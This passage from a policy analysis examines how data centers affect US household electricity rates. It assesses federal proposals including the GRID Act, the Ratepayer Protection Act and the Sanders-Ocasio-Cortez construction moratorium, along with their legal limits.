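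Data centers may still have played a part in those energy costs. On May 26, power lines in Data Center Alley, the cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, exceeded their limits for several hours. A storm also raises prices more when the grid has little spare capacity, and data centers use up some of that capacity.

Analysts also disagree about how much each cause contributed to higher capacity prices. E3 attributed about half of the first big jump, between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions, to growth in demand, and the rest to changes in market rules, plant closures, lower official ratings for fossil fuel plants and other limits on supply. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission also cites growing demand, plant closures and slow construction.

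In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI industry. They spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in the model will cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Imagine a small grid with 100 MW of power plants and 96 MW of demand. If a 3 MW plant closes, the remaining 97 MW are still enough. If a 3 MW data center opens instead, demand rises to 99 MW, which the plants can still meet. If both happen, 97 MW of plants face 99 MW of demand, and the price rises sharply. Either keeping the old plant or turning away the data center would have prevented the shortage, so an analyst could attribute the whole price increase to the closure or to the data center.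 The monitor's method is a reasonable way to estimate what data centers add, but it does not show that they are the only cause.

A construction halt would also do little to lower capacity charges through May 2029, because PJM has already held its main auctions for that period. Utility Dive (2026) reported that Monitoring Analytics called the effect of data centers "significant and irreversible" after the first three auctions. It also reported that the latest auction cleared at nearly the same price as the one before, so bills should change little when the new price takes effect in June 2028.

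### Why national and regional findings can both be right

PJM serves about a fifth of the US population. If data centers raised rates by 5 percent there and lowered them by 1 percent everywhere else, the national average would rise by only about 0.2 percent. A study that covers 2019 through 2025 also obscures the effect, because it includes only seven months of PJM's higher capacity prices.

The effect on bills also depends on how a utility gets its power. In much of the Northeast, utilities don't own power plants, so a jump in wholesale prices reaches their customers more directly, as Charles River Associates explained. Utilities that own plants, including Ameren Missouri, are less exposed to those prices. For their customers, the larger risk is that the utility builds too much or charges data centers too little.

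Researchers also define "cost shift" more narrowly than Hawley's guarantee of no rate increases would require. E3 studied Virginia, the world's largest data center market, for the state legislature's audit commission and found no evidence that data centers had shifted costs to households in the past. Such studies test whether each group of customers pays for the costs it causes. A data center that pays the same capacity price as everyone else can pass this test even if its demand raised that price for everyone, but the resulting rate increase would still violate Hawley's guarantee.

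The past may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Data centers used about 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024, and a Department of Energy study projected 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030, according to Lawson and colleagues. Utilities that had spare equipment in 2019 may have none left by 2030. Lawson and colleagues already count data centers among several causes of PJM's price increases in 2025 and 2026.

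They also cite two estimates of future costs. Researchers led by Carnegie Mellon University found that data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average US cost of generating electricity by 8 percent by 2030. A group led by North Carolina State University estimated that average electricity costs would rise by 6 to 29 percent nationally, depending on the scenario, and by up to 57 percent in some regions.

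The Carnegie Mellon figure covers generation alone, so the effect on a household's whole bill would be smaller. Both estimates depend heavily on how many data centers companies build, and forecasts of that number have tended to be too high. The models give good reason to expect more upward pressure on rates than in the past, but the range is too wide for a precise prediction.

### Large-load tariffs and Evergy's terms

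Many state regulators are trying to protect households with large-load tariffs, which set special prices and contract terms for very large electricity users. These tariffs usually put data centers in a separate customer class, which makes it easier to charge them for the plants and lines they need. The contract terms give the utility some protection if a data center uses less power than its operator promised.

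Missouri and Kansas regulators require data centers that buy power from Evergy to sign up for at least 12 years of service. Each month they must pay for at least 80 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, Higginbotham reported. A data center that leaves early still owes its minimum bills for the rest of the contract.

Under an 80 percent minimum, a data center that reserves 500 MW but uses only 250 still has to pay for 400, which discourages developers from reserving far more than they need. In the earlier example, if the whole $130 million were a charge for reserved power, the minimum would be $104 million, still enough to pay for the new equipment. But if the data center's full payment were $100 million, the minimum would be $80 million, and each household would pay $20 more a year.

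Twelve years is also short compared with the life of a power plant. Suppose the utility in the example spreads the cost of the new equipment over 30 years, and the data center pays $130 million a year for 12 years and then leaves. Each household would save $360 over those 12 years, then pay an extra $1,800 over the next 18, unless the utility found another customer for the equipment. A minimum bill also protects households only if the company that owes it can pay. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, and if that company goes bankrupt, the utility may recover little unless it holds collateral.

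These terms bind only companies that have signed a contract. Ameren cited the "likelihood" of new large users when it justified its Big Hollow projects, but if those users never sign, Ameren can't collect a minimum bill from them. Missouri law requires utilities to protect existing customers from data center costs, and in November 2025 the Public Service Commission approved special rates for Ameren's data center customers. The Consumers Council of Missouri, an advocacy group, argued that the rates did too little for households, but the commission refused to reconsider them, KRPS reported.

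A data center could also help raise household bills through fuel prices, even if it honors every term of its Evergy contract. Lawson and colleagues cite a federal forecast that natural gas use will grow more in power generation than in any other sector by 2050, largely because of data centers. If that growth drives up gas prices, utilities will pay more to run their existing plants, and households that heat with gas will pay more too.

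A contract with one utility also does not stop data centers elsewhere on the grid from raising wholesale prices. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies took Trump's ratepayer protection pledge in March 2026, but Bowring told Utility Dive that they could not keep it under PJM's rules because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, and he wants PJM to hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. PJM and FERC, not the states, would decide whether to make that change.

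## Federal proposals to protect households from data center costs

Congress could overrule PJM, FERC and the states on who pays for data centers' power. By the fall of 2026, its members had introduced several bills on this, most of which would make data centers pay for the equipment they need. Hawley's GRID Act would instead keep new data centers off the grid. Because he wrote it, it is the most likely model for the guarantee that would end his moratorium.

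### What the GRID Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* would cover private data centers that need 20 MW or more, except those serving certain federal agencies. Starting 180 days after enactment, no company could build, own or operate a covered data center unless all the center's energy, including backup power, came from sources separate from the grid. Violators would owe at least $1 million a day.

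Data centers already operating could stay on the grid for ten years if their owners obtained a Zero Rate Effect Certificate from the Department of Energy and renewed it every year. The secretary of energy would issue a certificate after finding that the data center will not increase other customers' rates. If a data center does increase rates, its owner could still qualify by paying "Rate Effect Credits" large enough to offset the increase. After ten years the certificates would end, and these data centers would have to leave the grid.

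The bill would also require companies to publish estimates of each data center's use of electricity, water, and other utilities for about the next five years. They would have to disclose land purchases, contracts with utilities, and any discounts or tax benefits tied to utility service. These rules would address the secrecy that Missouri Republicans complained about in the primaries, and they would be useful even if the rest of the bill failed.

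Senator Josh Hawley's office also said the act would guarantee consumers first priority on the grid. The bill directs the secretary to put household rates ahead of those paid by other customers, but it does not require grid operators to cut off data centers before homes in an emergency.

### A new 100 MW data center

If the GRID Act became law, a company that started building a 100 MW data center that day would have to generate all of the center's electricity, about as much as 80,000 homes use. The company would also need spare generators, because it couldn't rely on the hundreds of other power plants on the grid if one of its own failed. Four 25 MW gas turbines would meet the center's full demand, but the company would have to buy six to keep it running with one turbine down for maintenance and another broken.

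For the power plant, it would also have to sign a project labor agreement, a contract with construction unions that sets terms before work begins. The plant would have to meet pollution rules based on its actual use and emissions, a clause that seems aimed at companies that might run "emergency" generators all year.

Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, defended this approach in Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences*. "The bill's merit is its simplicity," he wrote in February. A utility barred from connecting a data center would have no reason to build a substation for it and charge other customers. The data center also would not buy capacity in PJM's auction, so it could not raise the price, and regulators would not have to work out its share of any costs.

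Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a Washington firm, told Axios that the bill could stall many projects already in development, because lenders would pull back once access to power became uncertain. The bill's definitions support him, since a data center that is not yet operating counts as new. Even if the 100 MW building were nearly finished, with a signed utility contract and an opening date a year away, its owner would have to find another source of power. Almost no one could build a power plant in 180 days, so for projects without their own plants, the GRID Act would itself work as a moratorium for several years. Passing it to end Hawley's moratorium would therefore leave much of the construction stopped.

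Craig Lawrence, a partner at the investment firm Energy Transition Ventures, doubted that the bill was constitutional, because states regulate utilities, and predicted that courts would overturn it. Its drafters evidently expected this objection, since the bill opens with findings that data centers and their power sources affect interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate. Lawrence's argument looks weak because the main prohibition applies to private companies and does not order state commissions to do anything.

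### An existing 100 MW data center

If the same data center had already been running on the grid for three years, its owner would have 180 days to get a certificate. Before issuing one, the department would have to study who pays for the lines and equipment that serve the building, how much power it draws when demand peaks, and how it affects capacity charges and wholesale prices, locally and across the region. The bill sets no deadline for that study, so an owner who applied promptly could still face fines of about $365 million a year while waiting, unless the department wrote rules to prevent it.

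The credits could also be very large. If the department found that the data center raised the regional capacity price from $100 to $110 per megawatt per day, and other customers buy 10,000 MW, those customers would pay an extra $36.5 million a year. The data center would pay about $4 million for its own capacity, so its owner would owe credits worth nine times that bill. Most studies of cost shifts would not find that this data center shifted costs, but the GRID Act would still require the credits, so it is much closer to Hawley's "no rate increases".

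The secretary would decide who receives the credits. If the money went to a utility, a state commission might have to order the utility to pass it on to households, and the bill doesn't require that.

### Can anyone prove that a data center has no effect on rates?

The department can't observe a single data center's effect on prices, so it would have to estimate it by modeling the grid without the building and comparing prices. Monitoring Analytics does this for all the data centers in PJM together. The GRID Act requires testing them one at a time, which can give absurd results.

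A region could have twenty 100 MW data centers and a capacity auction with a price cap of $325 per megawatt per day. Without the data centers, the price would be $200, and with nineteen of them it would reach the cap. Removing any one of the twenty would not lower the price, so each passes the test on capacity charges, although together they raise the price other customers pay by $125. Price caps have held down the results of two PJM auctions, so this could easily happen.

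Without a cap, the opposite error is possible. If supply is tight enough, removing any one of the twenty data centers might lower the price by $30. The twenty owners would then owe credits for a combined increase of $600, when the real increase was $125. The sensible fix is to measure the effect of all the data centers as a group and divide the cost among them. The secretary may have the discretion to do this, but the bill describes a separate study of each one.

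The bill also does not specify the baseline for judging whether a data center raises rates. A data center that has been on the grid for three years does not raise today's rates by staying there. Compared with a grid it had never joined, it might raise rates a lot, or lower them by sharing the cost of old wires. A secretary who favors data centers could therefore certify nearly all of them, while one who opposes them could refuse most.

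Yearly renewal helps with forecasting errors, because the department could use each year's results to set the next year's credits. But the bill gives households no refund for a year when the estimate was too low. If the best estimate were a range, such as from a saving of $5 million to a cost of $10 million, the department would still have to decide whether that counts as zero.

### Costs that would still reach households

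A data center off the grid can still affect other customers' rates if it runs on gas, because it buys that gas in the same market as utilities and households. The GRID Act is based on the assumption that it can't, so a new data center would never face the rate test. At typical efficiency, a 100 MW gas plant that runs all year burns as much gas as more than 100,000 homes. A data center might even use more gas off the grid, where it could not draw on existing nuclear plants and wind farms.

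Turbines pose a similar problem. A company with no grid to fall back on might buy six turbines instead of four. If manufacturers' order books are full, those extra orders will make utilities wait longer or pay more for their own turbines, and regulators will usually let them recover the cost from customers. One data center would not noticeably affect gas or turbine prices, but hundreds could. Companies could avoid the gas problem by using solar panels and batteries, though they would need a great many of both to keep a large data center running through a cloudy week.

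In March, energy market experts disputed President Trump's claim that data centers would protect the public by supplying their own electricity (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026, *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge*). Trump's proposal was looser than Hawley's because companies could stay connected to the grid, but the competition for fuel and equipment would be much the same.

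The GRID Act is meant to prevent rate increases, but it could also cause them directly when existing data centers leave. Suppose the 100 MW data center pays its utility $60 million a year. About $40 million covers fuel and power that the utility would no longer have to buy, and $20 million helps pay for plants and wires it has already built. After the ten years, someone else would have to pay that $20 million. If it were split among 500,000 households, each would pay $40 more a year. A contract with a minimum bill, like Evergy's, might cover part of the gap for a few years. The utility could look for another large customer, but the GRID Act would rule out private data centers of 20 MW or more.

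New data centers kept off the grid would never contribute to its shared costs. Where data centers have held rates down slightly, households would lose a small saving. In PJM, keeping them off the grid would relieve an expensive shortage. A single national rule is therefore hard to justify on rates alone, and Missouri is outside PJM, the region that would gain most.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

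The House chose a much milder bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340). It would amend a 1978 law under which Congress lists standards for utilities and each state commission decides whether to adopt them. The committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), adds a standard for new contracts with data centers that need 100 MW or more. Under this standard, a data center's rates should recover the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant, line or local equipment it needs, even if the data center closes early. Utilities should also demand financial security before building anything for it.

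A state that adopted this standard would protect households fairly well against the cost of stranded equipment. The bill would require state commissions to begin considering the standard within a year and decide within two, but they could reject it.

The committee version exempts states from the procedure if they already have a comparable standard, have held a proceeding on one, or have had a legislative vote on one. Missouri, Hawley's own state, would probably qualify because its commission approved special rates for Ameren's data center customers in 2025, so the act might change nothing there. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" the states' existing move toward large-load tariffs, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

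The standard would barely cover the hypothetical new data center, and a developer could avoid the standard by planning for 99 MW. It would not cover the existing data center unless its operator signed a new contract. Neither data center would have to compensate other customers for higher capacity prices.

An earlier version of the bill could have applied to any project with a peak demand of 100 MW or more. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reported that the committee limited it to data centers, although technology companies have maintained that regulators should treat them like other large power users. The companies have a point, since a steel mill that needs 100 MW can require the same new power line.

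### How the bill passed the House and failed in the Senate

The House passed the act on September 16, 2026, by 417 votes to 3. All three opponents were progressive Democrats, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026). The act could not ensure that companies building large data centers pay for their electricity and infrastructure, because any state could reject its standard. *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), from Speaker Mike Johnson's office, nevertheless described it as legislation "to ensure" that they pay. Supporters quoted in *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (ABC News, 2026) more accurately called it a "modest first start".

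The next day Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. He warned that if people believed every new data center would raise their bills, communities would reject the projects and construction would slow. Hawley had made nearly the same prediction in March. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected that the standard was voluntary and asked the Senate to pass his own bill instead. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, then objected to Heinrich's request, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

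Republican leaders tried again on September 30, but the vote to take up the bill was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 it needed. Majority Leader John Thune accused Democrats of wanting to deny Republicans a win before the election, while Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless", according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Thune may have been right about Democrats' motive, but Schumer's description was fair.

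Hawley must have joined every other Republican in voting to take up the act, since it received 57 votes and, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*, Republicans held 53 seats and only four Democrats voted yes. His vote doesn't mean he would have accepted the act as the guarantee he sought, because a senator can vote to take up a weak bill in order to amend it or because it is better than nothing.

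### Heinrich's alternative

Heinrich's bill has a similar name to Hawley's but works very differently. The U.S. Senate's *Guarding Ratepayers from Increased Demand-costs Savings Act of 2026* (2026), or GRID Savings Act, would give FERC a year to write binding rules for connecting new or expanded users of 150 MW or more to the transmission system. These users could stay on the grid, but they would have to pay the entire cost of any connection equipment that serves only them and put up security in case their projects failed.

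The data center would also pay for upgrades to shared lines, but it would get the money back as credits on its transmission charges. If it spent $50 million strengthening a shared line and owed $10 million a year in transmission charges, it could pay no transmission charges for five years. The credits are meant to avoid charging it twice for the same line, but they also mean that other customers eventually share the cost. The bill would therefore make large data centers bear the full cost only of equipment that nobody else uses, though KSL reported that they would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

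The bill's cost rules cover transmission, so they would not make a data center pay for new power plants or for its effect on capacity prices. The bill also excludes ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas. The 100 MW data center, whether new or existing, would be too small for the bill to apply.

The bill would be a major change because FERC has not historically had power over these connections, Latitude Media reported. Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, argued in October 2025 that FERC already has authority over large users connected to interstate lines, so the two parties are closer on this issue than the Senate votes suggest. Heinrich said the bill would be a top priority if he became committee chair in 2027, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*.

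### Trump's pledge and Britt's call to make it law

The White House has relied on promises from companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4. They agreed to build, bring or buy new power generation and to pay for the infrastructure that delivers it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and equipment brought online for them even if they don't use the electricity, Power Magazine reported. On July 23 Trump opened the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (2026). By September it had more than 300 signatories.

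In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies "guarantee" that their data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. Hawley's office later asked for something very close to this wording. But the pledge is voluntary. Travis Fisher, an energy expert at the libertarian Cato Institute, said the pledge and the House bill had the right goal but that neither had "much force behind it". He wants more competition in electricity markets instead. A company that kept its promise could still push up prices in PJM's shared auction.

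Trump would probably have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act, though the evidence comes mainly from its supporters. Its sponsor, Gabe Evans of Colorado, said it "codifies" the pledge, according to Broadband Breakfast. Portuondo and Davidson reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House energy committee, argued privately that it fit White House objectives. Roll Call described it more cautiously as codifying portions of the pledge. The bill required little of the companies and nothing that would slow data center construction, which Trump strongly favors. He said in early September that places that refused data centers would end up "backwards and poor".

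In *Britt*, an interview for Semafor that month (Everett, 2026), Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, said she would "love to see" Congress turn the pledge into law. She did not describe a bill of her own, though she sounded favorable to Husted's. To make the pledge enforceable, Congress would have to define a rate increase, choose an agency to measure it and set a penalty. Husted's bill does none of this, while Hawley's GRID Act attempts all three. Britt supports roughly the same guarantee as Hawley, but she opposes a national moratorium and thinks communities should decide for themselves.

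### Which proposal would meet Hawley's condition

Hawley's spokesperson called for Congress to guarantee by law that rates would not increase. The pledge is not a law, and the Ratepayer Protection Act would let any state decline to protect its households. Heinrich's bill is binding, but it would not change the capacity market, where data centers have cost customers the most. Only the GRID Act, Hawley's own bill, comes close to the guarantee his spokesperson described.

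Even so, the GRID Act could not deliver what the spokesperson promised. It would stop utilities from passing on the cost of connecting new data centers and keep those data centers out of the capacity market, but they could still bid up the price of gas and turbines. The act could also raise rates when existing data centers left the grid. How well it protected households in the meantime would depend heavily on how the energy secretary chose to measure a rate increase.

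A better guarantee would probably leave data centers on the grid and charge them for their combined effect on other customers. Each year a regulator would estimate that effect for each region, bill the data centers, credit the money to households, and correct the previous year's mistakes. Companies would dispute the estimates, and households would still be exposed to higher gas prices. But data centers would keep paying their share of grid costs, and developers could build without waiting years for turbines. The GRID Act's Rate Effect Credits are a rough version of this. Hawley would need to open them to new data centers, apply the test to data centers as a group, and drop the ten-year limit.

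## How a national construction ban would work in law

Hawley wants construction to stop before Congress agrees on a guarantee, but he has published no text for such a ban. The closest model is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced as S. 4214 in March. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez's H.R. 9442, would impose the same ban on the same terms.

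### Which data centers the ban would cover

Under the Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill, a site of any size counts as an AI data center if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale". A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

A rack of ordinary business servers usually draws less than 10 kilowatts, while a rack of recent AI chips can draw more than 100, so the rack test separates the two fairly well. The liquid cooling test is less precise because some cryptocurrency mines and scientific supercomputers also use liquid cooling and draw more than 20 megawatts. The ban would apply to them even if they never ran an AI model. Unlike the GRID Act, the bill makes no exception for data centers that serve federal agencies.

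Developers could not easily avoid the threshold by dividing a campus. The bill counts adjacent or connected sites under common control together, so three neighboring 15 MW buildings owned by three subsidiaries of one company would count as 45 MW. Three unrelated companies could still build 15 MW each on neighboring sites if they did not run AI "at scale", a term the bill does not define.

### What would stop, and who would enforce it

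The construction or upgrading of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed" from the day the bill became law. "Proceed" is the more important verb because it would stop work already in progress. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) describes the bill as a nationwide halt on construction and upgrades. The bill has no grace period and no exception for projects with permits or signed contracts. It also has no provision for a crew to brace an unfinished wall, though a court would probably allow that.

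Data centers already in operation could keep running. The ban also would not apply to a utility's power plants and transmission lines outside the data center site. A utility could therefore keep building this equipment for data centers that might never open, and households could have to pay for it unless state regulators stepped in.

The secretary of energy would enforce the ban and could issue subpoenas, send written questions, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. But the Energy Department does not issue the permits that most data centers need, so the power over permits would seldom matter. The bill also sets no fine, whereas the GRID Act does.

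The Justice Department could probably ask a federal court to order a company to stop building, and a company that ignored the order would be in contempt. But an administration that wanted more data centers could decline to sue, and the bill gives neighbors no right to sue in its place.

### Reports and export controls

Every quarter the secretary would have to publish a report on each AI data center, including its energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages, financing and agreements over land and utilities. The report would also have to include a certification that the data center has used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many owners could not truthfully certify this, including Google for its Kansas City campus, which has a property tax waiver. The bill sets no consequence for a missing certification.

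The bill would also require the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of the United States. Almost no country has such laws, so the prohibition would initially apply to nearly all US allies as well as to China. Its likely purpose is to keep companies from moving construction abroad.

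These export controls would also outlast the moratorium, because they depend on the destination country's laws and the bill does not lift them when construction resumes in the United States. Congress could end the ban on building data centers in Ohio while American companies still could not ship AI servers to Canada.

### How each moratorium would end

| | Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill | Hawley's spokesperson |
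|---|---|---|
| Electricity | New data centers do not increase consumers' utility or electricity bills | "No rate increases" |
| AI safety | Federal approval of AI products before release | Not mentioned |
| Jobs and wealth | Policies to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth | Not mentioned |
| Environment | No worsening of climate change or environmental harm | Not mentioned |
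| Local consent | Affected communities can approve or reject projects | Not mentioned |
| Subsidies | None for new data centers | Not mentioned |
| Labor | Union jobs with strong standards | Not mentioned |
| Formal ending | A law that expressly terminates the moratorium | Not specified |

If Congress imposed both moratoriums in January 2027 and passed the GRID Act that June, Hawley's would presumably end then. The other would continue until Congress had also settled how to approve AI products, prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth, which could take many years.

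Only the last row of the table would be legally binding. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal the ban in a single sentence without meeting any of the other conditions. If it met all of them but left out that sentence, the ban would continue. The other conditions are what Sanders wants in exchange for letting construction resume.

Hawley's ban would need a similar clause specifying when it ends. Without one, a developer could go to court after any new law on electricity costs and argue that the law was the promised guarantee. A judge would then have to decide whether a law as weak as the Ratepayer Protection Act was enough to end the ban.

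The bill's list is long because Sanders wrote the bill mainly to address AI. Its findings include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause their most advanced training for at least six months. Electricity comes up once, in a description of Meta's data center in Louisiana, and household bills do not come up. Some supporters have other priorities. Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, talked about energy prices and pollution when she urged the bill's passage in November, the Times Republican reported.

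The findings also cite the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as willing to support a pause or slowdown, but only if other countries join. The bill tries to meet that condition only through its export controls. Hawley's moratorium does not need other countries to take part, because data center construction in China does not affect household electricity rates in Missouri.

Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, has suggested a different way to end a statewide moratorium there. It would lift for each project that does not raise water or electricity bills, does not pollute and does not involve secrecy agreements or special deals for developers, according to Newsweek. If Hawley adopted this approach, Congress would not have to pass a second law before anyone could build. But an agency would have to judge each project's effect on bills, and it would face the same difficulties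 as with the GRID Act's certificates.

### Three projects under each moratorium

Suppose an insurance company is building a 10 MW data center for its email, payroll and customer records. The building is below the Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill's 20 MW threshold, so the company could finish it. If the company also planned to run an AI model there, it would have to work out whether that use was "at scale". A model that reads 200 claims a day for staff probably would not count, but one that answers questions from a million customers might.

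Hawley has not given a minimum size for the data centers his moratorium would cover. If he used the GRID Act's minimum, the insurer could build its data center regardless of what it ran there, but if he set no minimum, it would have to stop construction.

A hypothetical developer is building a 300 MW AI campus with three 100 MW halls. The first is running, the second has walls and a roof, and the third is only a foundation. Under the Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill, the first could stay open, but work on the other two would have to stop at once, even if the servers for the second had already arrived. If the developer had borrowed $2 billion at 7 percent to build those two halls, it would owe $140 million a year in interest while they stood idle.

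The developer might also owe its utility a minimum bill, as Evergy's customers do, and would probably argue that the ban excused it from paying. If it won, the cost of the lines and substations could raise rates for the utility's other customers, whom the ban was meant to protect.

Hawley has not said whether he would stop such a campus. If he exempted approved projects, as Independence did, the developer could finish all three halls. His silence on this point is the most important gap in his statement, because many large campuses will already be under construction by the time any moratorium could pass.

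The Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill would forbid the owner of a 50 MW data center built in 2015 from replacing its servers with newer ones if the site already runs AI at scale. This would be true even if the new servers did the same work with less electricity. The bill would also seem to forbid installing a quieter cooling system, because it has no exception for improvements that neighbors would welcome.

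The wording is less clear if the owner wants to convert the site to AI. The ban on upgrades applies to existing AI data centers, and the site would not become one until the work was done. A court would probably treat the conversion as construction of a new AI data center, since otherwise the owner of any old data center could avoid the ban by converting it.

Electricity rates depend more on how much power a data center uses than on the type of server it runs. Lawmakers who wanted only to protect rates would have little reason to block an upgrade that kept a site's demand at 50 MW, but good reason to block one that doubled it. Hawley has not said how he would treat either kind of upgrade.

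### Congress's power over construction

Congress has no general power over land use, so a national ban has to rest on a power the Constitution grants it, most likely the power to regulate interstate commerce. A Congressional Research Service report of September 3, 2026, examined this question, according to a summary by Legis1. Lower courts have widely held that the internet is both a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce, roughly like a highway and the trucks on it. No court has directly decided whether data centers, which are vital to the internet, also fall into these categories.

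Congress would probably win a Commerce Clause challenge to the ban. In 1981, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*, the Supreme Court upheld federal rules on strip mining, including on private land, because coal mining affects interstate commerce. A large data center that serves customers in many states is at least as commercial as a coal mine. A small one that runs AI only for its owner would make a better test case for opponents, but in 1942 the court let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals.

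Sanders could have made his bill easier to defend by including findings on interstate commerce, as the GRID Act does. Courts do not require such findings, but the findings help when a law regulates an area that states and cities usually control. Congress could also discourage data centers without banning them. One bill in this Congress, for instance, would tax the electricity they use.

Congress can forbid companies to build data centers, but it cannot order cities to refuse them building permits. Under the Supreme Court's anti-commandeering doctrine, Congress may not order state or local lawmakers or officials to act or not to act. In 2018 the Court used this doctrine to strike down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting. Newsweek's definition of Hawley's moratorium includes the "approval" of data centers, but a federal law that told cities to stop approving them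 would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

The Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill avoids this problem because it bans the construction itself, but it would be harder to enforce. The federal government could not make local building inspectors, who already visit these sites, enforce the ban, so the Energy Department would need its own inspectors.

The doctrine is a bigger obstacle to Hawley's guarantee on household bills than to his construction ban. Congress cannot simply order state commissions to keep data center costs off those bills. It can require them to consider doing so, the approach the Ratepayer Protection Act takes, or offer them money. Legis1 reported that one bill in this Congress would make certain Energy Department grants conditional on state regulators certifying that rates for households and small businesses include no costs of meeting data centers' demand.

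That certification is close to what Hawley wants, but a state could turn down the money. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not attach conditions so coercive that a state has no real choice.

Congress could instead give FERC more authority over rates and contracts that states now control. Ari Peskoe of Harvard expects some of the resulting disputes between states and FERC to end up in court (Davidson 2026, *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*). It is unclear whether Hawley's moratorium would take effect again if a court struck down the guarantee after construction had resumed, so his bill would need to settle that in advance.

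### Compensation for property owners

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts property rights severely enough. The leading case on temporary building bans is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

In the early 1980s, the planning agency for Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, stopped virtually all building on the most sensitive land around the lake for 32 months. Soil and nutrients washing off developed land were feeding algae and clouding the water, and the agency needed time to write a plan. Several hundred owners of vacant lots sued, arguing that a ban on all economic use of their land, however short, required compensation.

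The court rejected that argument by 6 votes to 3. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that whether a moratorium is a taking depends on the circumstances. He worried that an automatic rule would make governments pay for ordinary delays in issuing building permits. The dissenters counted the delay as nearly six years and thought the owners deserved compensation, according to CP&DR, a publication on California land use.

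Under the decision, the government may still have to compensate owners for a temporary ban. The owners challenged the ban as a whole and did not argue on appeal that their individual losses were severe enough to win. Courts usually decide such claims by weighing the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action, a test from the 1978 case *Penn Central*. The trial judge in the Tahoe case had applied that test and found no taking, partly because the average owner waited 25 years between buying a lot and building a house.

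The developer of the half-built 300 MW campus would have a much stronger claim. It invested billions of dollars relying on valid permits, and even a one-year delay would cost it heavily. The Sanders-Ocasio-Cortez bill also has no end date, and Stevens acknowledged that moratoriums of more than a year may deserve special skepticism. But the developer could still run its first hall and use the rest of the land for something else, such as a warehouse. Owners seldom win under the *Penn Central* test, and someone who had only bought a field hoping to build a data center would very probably lose.

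A developer that won in court would get money, but the ban would stay in place. If a court valued the lost use of the two unfinished halls at $200 million a year, a three-year halt meant to protect ratepayers would cost federal taxpayers $600 million for that campus alone. Hawley could avoid most of this risk by exempting projects already under construction, though that would make the halt much weaker.

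### Whether a president could act without Congress

No existing law appears to let a president or a federal agency stop data center construction nationwide. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. More recently the court has required agencies to show clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, which would surely include a halt to data center construction.

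Federal agencies could delay some projects, because certain power plants, pipelines and power lines that serve data centers need federal permits. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* covers these permits. The government can also refuse to lease its own land. But most data centers stand on private land, and courts would probably overturn a blanket refusal to issue permits if the permit laws gave no basis for it.

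A president could come closer to imposing the bill's export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the executive branch restrict shipments of technology for national security or foreign policy reasons.

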